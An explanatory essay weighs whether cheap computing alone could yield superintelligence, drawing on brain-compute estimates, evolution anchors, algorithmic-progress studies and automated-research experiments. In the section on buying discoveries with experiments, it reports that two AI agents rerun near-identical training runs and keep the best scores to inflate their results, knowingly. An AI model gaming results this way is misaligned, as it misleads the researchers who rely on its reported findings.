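We can't tell from the number of agents how much time the large group saved. Under Amdahl's law, if 1 percent of the work had to be done in sequence, 10,000 agents would finish only 99 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about a year, not a century, and the 10,000 agents would have spent most of their 100 agent-years waiting or duplicating effort. If the work was almost perfectly divisible, the speedup could have been close to 10,000. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on the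 same problem with, say, 100 or 1,000 agents and compare the times.

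## Would cheap hardware alone produce superintelligence?

Cheap hardware alone would probably not produce superintelligence at any price that present trends will reach. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. To build one, developers also need a program that turns computing power into intelligence, or a search that can find such a program. A large enough search might need few new ideas, but by the best-known estimate it would take far more computing power than any budget could buy.

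People make three different claims about hardware and superintelligence. The sufficiency claim is that existing ideas plus enough cheap computing would produce superintelligence. The necessity claim is that nobody can produce it without a great deal of computing. The discovery claim is that cheap computing helps researchers find the software that is still missing. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the other two, and most of the evidence supports that position.

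The necessity claim is the least disputed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growing computing power, for both training and running models, as "the key to AI progress", with algorithms and data as other important factors. That growth requires plentiful hardware, but falling prices are only one way to get it. Larger budgets supplied about three-quarters of the growth in AI computing since 2018. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking doesn't need a data centre in principle, though finding an equally efficient design might require one.

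### Hardware as powerful as a brain

The oldest argument for sufficiency compares computers with brains. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons. If each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons, and sends 100 signals a second through them, the total is

10¹¹ × (10³ to 10⁴) × 10² = 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ signals a second

The argument treats each signal as one operation. Kurzweil's 2001 essay used 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶.

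The assumed firing rate is probably much too high. Active neurons can fire 100 times a second, but common estimates of the average are around once a second or lower. That would reduce the total to 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵. Other corrections raise it, because imitating one signal may take several operations and the branches of a neuron also do some processing. Moravec got 10¹⁴ without counting neurons, by estimating how much computing it takes to match the retina's image processing and scaling up by the size of the brain.

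Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compared several such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, but considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

The "price of a brain" is about seventy times higher if we count memory instead of arithmetic, and both are reasonable ways of counting. Nvidia's GB300 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so five of them would exceed 10¹⁶. At about $42,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's chip data imply, they would cost $210,000. But a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 100 terabytes of memory if each synapse takes one byte. At 288 gigabytes per chip, that is about 350 chips, or nearly $15 million.

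Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, but no human-level AI followed, because nobody had written the software for it. This is consistent with Kurzweil's view that brain-level hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain.

Brains also learn, so a fairer comparison includes upbringing. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ by age thirty. Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, released in 2023, is about twenty times higher. GPT-4 could reproduce far more facts than any person but was much worse than people at many long tasks. The thirty-year figure doesn't include the evolution that shaped the brain before birth.

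### Rerunning evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a computer that simulated evolution on a large enough scale might do the same. This is the strongest argument that computing power could be enough, because the computer would find intelligence by search and its operators would need to understand very little about how minds work.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, for a total of about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes about a thousand times more. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not make a full rerun affordable, although an efficient search might skip much of what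 evolution did.

Ajeya Cotra (2020) reached a lower figure in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Most animals with nervous systems have been tiny, so Cotra took something like a small worm as typical. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

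Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast, alongside others that put the requirement much lower.

A GB300 running for four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, at 40 percent of its peak speed would perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or 2.7 × 10¹⁸ for each dollar of its purchase price. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would cost about $3.7 × 10²², some 300 million times the world's yearly economic output. This leaves out servers, buildings and electricity. At the B300's rental price of late November 2026, which covers those and the owner's profit, the cost would be about nine times higher.

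If performance per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, the time until the purchase cost falls to a trillion dollars is

years = ln(cost today / $1 trillion) / ln(1 + g)

Epoch AI estimates recent growth at 49 percent a year, and the low end of recent estimates is around 37 percent. The table shows the wait at both rates and how much a more efficient search would shorten it.

| Efficiency of the search | Cost on a GB300 | Years at 49% a year | Years at 37% a year |
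|---|---|---|---|
| Same as evolution | $37 sextillion | 61 | 77 |
| 1,000 times better | $37 quintillion | 44 | 55 |
| 1 million times better | $37 quadrillion | 26 | 33 |
| 1 billion times better | $37 trillion | 9 | 11 |

The trend can't continue for the 61 or 77 years in the first row. Spending a trillion dollars on 10⁴¹ operations allows 10⁻²⁹ dollars for each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys about 4.5 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a sixth of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature under Landauer's principle. Electricity would have to become far cheaper, or engineers would have to build reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits.

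A search much more efficient than evolution is plausible. Evolution also selected for disease resistance, camouflage and everything else that helps an animal breed, and it tested each change over whole lifetimes. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. But they would need a test that rewards intelligence at every stage from worm to human, and designing one takes the kind of insight that cheap hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. The estimate also includes only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems. Simulating an environment rich enough to reward thinking could take more computation than simulating the brains in it.

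Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it failed on almost every similar planet. If only one rerun of evolution in a thousand succeeded, success would take a thousand times as much computing on average, which adds 17 to 22 years to the wait. They partly answered this worry with animals such as crows and octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses became clever, so these cases suggest that at least some of the steps toward intelligence were not rare accidents.

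### A trillion times more computing

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, asked what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 but a trillion times as much computing power. Answering this question requires no estimate of evolution.

Kokotajlo described five projects. The first trains a huge game-playing network on text and a large library of video games. The second enlarges the language model GPT-3 and organises many copies into a kind of bureaucracy. The third evolves creatures in a virtual world, and the fourth designs machines by brute-force physical simulation. The fifth builds a rough copy of a scanned brain, then trains it to make up for missing detail. Kokotajlo thought it very likely that at least one would produce AI able to transform the world. If he was right, the remaining obstacle in 2020 was mainly the amount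 of computing power.

The thought experiment is useful because it turns a vague disagreement into a quantitative question. It doesn't answer that question, since nobody could try the projects. Some would also need data, simulators and ways to score success, which cheap chips don't provide. AI able to transform the world need not be superintelligent, although it might help build a superintelligent system.

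GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a trillion times more is 3 × 10³⁵. On the same assumptions as before, that many operations would cost about $110 quadrillion on GB300s. The cost would fall to a trillion dollars after 29 years if operations per dollar grew 49 percent a year, or after 37 years at 37 percent. Reaching that cost would require about 10,000 times less energy per operation than today, which physics allows.

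Training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is four of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude. The results have been impressive enough to make his view more credible. But developers also changed their methods, for instance by training models to reason at length before answering, so the past six years don't show what more computing power would have done with the methods of 2020.

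At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, the other eight orders of magnitude would take about 11 years. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and 11 more years of that would multiply them by almost a million. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, the same gain would take 46 to 59 years.

### Allen, Kurzweil and the missing software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known argument against relying on hardware in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might keep improving exponentially but denied that software would keep pace. They argued that building a program as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this kind of knowledge grows slowly and irregularly. They described a "complexity brake", in which researchers need more special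 cases and new theories to explain a natural system such as the brain as they learn more about it.

Kurzweil replied a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He estimated that the genome, which holds the instructions for growing a brain, compresses to only about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. The brain's trillions of connections must therefore come largely from repeating simple patterns and from learning.

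Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a production-planning problem studied by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but it took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to that 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

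In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) looked at areas such as chess, factoring and machine learning, and found that better algorithms had usually contributed from half as much as hardware to about the same amount. This supports Kurzweil on the speed of software, at least for problems that researchers can already state and score, but Allen was writing about a program that nobody knew how to specify.

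Progress over the last fifteen years has weakened one part of Allen's case, because language models became capable without anyone first working out a detailed theory of human thought. Training adjusts billions of weights automatically, and developers still understand little of what the weights do. But cheap chips did not supply the networks and training methods that made this possible; people had to invent them. Those inventions are simpler than the theory Allen expected and closer in size to the compact recipe that Kurzweil described.

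In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that human-level AI could arrive suddenly if software is what holds it back. While researchers look for the right program, hardware keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful. Once they find the program, they can run many copies immediately. If hardware is the limit instead, the first human-level AI needs the largest computer in existence, and copies become affordable only gradually.

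The surplus could be large. The biggest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a program needed Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human, about 1.5 million copies could run there. If it needed 10¹⁷, about 15,000 could. So even if Allen is right about software, cheap hardware would matter, because it would determine how many copies could run as soon as the software existed.

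### The falling price of AI ability

AI users mostly care what a given level of ability costs, and that cost has been falling much faster than the price of computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

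In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Chip performance per dollar, growing at 49 percent a year, rises only 1.8-fold in 18 months.

The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up, so some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

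Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series in the comparison stops in 2001, and that AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. The early cut-off probably makes little difference. If AI prices fell six times as fast as computing prices in logarithmic terms, computing improved by about 53 percent a year, close to the recent rate for AI chips. A better objection, from a reader's comment on the original post, is that finished work also involves failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, which may get cheaper much more slowly than answering a test question.

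Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, then fitted

ln(price of running the test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)

where the score is on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient c shows how fast the price changes for a constant score. This method accounts for newer models that charge less per token but use many more tokens to reason.

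They then tried to separate the causes. An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone can run it, and competition should keep its price near the cost of the hardware. The price decline for these models therefore reflects little change in profit margins. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, including better training data. That makes algorithms a larger cause than either hardware or competition.

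These results count against the idea that AI progress comes only from cheaper computing, but the same study shows why hardware still matters. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, and developers spent the savings and more on reaching higher scores. The cost of running the best models on the tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending on each run.

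Large models also help create cheap ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one, so the small model gets some of the benefit of an expensive training run without repeating it. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress. A company with efficient algorithms but little hardware could copy a frontier model this way, but only after someone else had built it.

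### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some improved algorithms help only slightly on a small computer. Earlier research estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold when combined with others from published research.

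Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers compared it with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token after another, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with training compute. When they extrapolated to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this switch.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute in some unit, and a new method's error is proportional to C^(−0.06). To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2. The new method is therefore C^0.2 times as efficient, which is about 4 times at 1,000 units of compute and about 250 times at a trillion.

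Nobody can fully divide the credit for such a gain between software and hardware, because it took both, just as progress in chipmaking took both money and physics. The extrapolation to large models is uncertain, since nobody trains an LSTM at that size to check. But if it is even roughly right, the price of ability would not keep falling 13-fold a year for long without hardware growth.

The same result supports the discovery claim. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments may reject a method whose benefits appear at large scale, or never learn which of several good ideas is best. Cheaper hardware lets it run experiments large enough to find out.

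### Buying discoveries with experiments

Researchers at AI companies act as if computing helps them make discoveries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. They apparently considered losing a given share of compute worse than losing the same share of colleagues.

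If AI agents could do the research themselves, cheaper hardware might lead directly to better software. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to training methods, a computer tests them and the results guide the next round. In ten rounds, the system raised the score one model reached after further training from 48 to 69 percent, and cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. However, the models tended to stop finding improvements early, and more search only sometimes helped. People had done much better in a public competition to train a similar small model, where successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4.

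Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a method for improving an already trained model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it.

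Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye corrected for its slower training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from combining existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents used part of their computing to make bad results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of 10 runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Ten times as much hardware would therefore have raised the best score of a useless method without improving the method.

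Newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, using a partial reconstruction of the method. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This is only one research problem, though, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure. Agents with thousands of dollars to spend worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

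The evaluation group METR (2026) describes a pattern that would explain these failures. AI agents get better results than people given the same small research budget, but people do better with large budgets because returns on spending diminish sooner for agents. METR calls the budget at which the two are equal the agent's "expenditure horizon". Cheaper chips would let an agent reach its best results for less money, but improving on those results takes a better agent.

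The plateau has been rising. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks at OpenAI that agents complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing code for running models (25 percent). METR notes that the expenditure horizon will stop being meaningful once agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's. From then on, a laboratory could turn computing into research at any budget, and the discovery claim would come close to the sufficiency claim. Even so, AI as Normal Technology lists limits that might remain, including the need to collect data from real-world experiments.

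### More minds or faster ones

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Cheap hardware leads most directly to the collective form of superintelligence. Suppose a company can afford to run 10,000 agents. If performance per dollar rises by 37 to 49 percent a year and the agents stay the same, the same budget will run 230,000 to 540,000 agents after ten years. Each agent will still think at its old speed unless the new chips also read memory faster and exchange results with less delay.

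A large group of agents is not automatically a collective superintelligence. OpenAI's 10,000 agents proved a famous theorem in 88 hours, but that was one problem with a checkable answer, and Bostrom's definition requires superior performance across many very general fields. More copies of the same model may add little if they all tend to have the same ideas, and the early saturation in automated research suggests that they do. Human scientists differ in training, taste and stubbornness, so they are less likely to all miss the same thing.

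Extra agents also can't shorten a series of research steps that each depend on the last. If each of 200 experiments determines the next and takes an agent a day to plan, a million agents still need at least 200 days. An agent that thought ten times as fast could finish the planning in 20 days, though the time needed to run the experiments might then limit progress.

Cheap hardware can also improve quality by letting developers train larger models or train them for longer. This is the most realistic way cheap hardware could lead to superintelligence, but it depends on whether today's training methods keep working at much larger scales.

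Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A collective of cheap agents might design faster chips or discover how to train a smarter model. Cheap hardware would then have led to superintelligence through the agents' inventions, but only if someone had first developed software that made the agents good enough to do this work.
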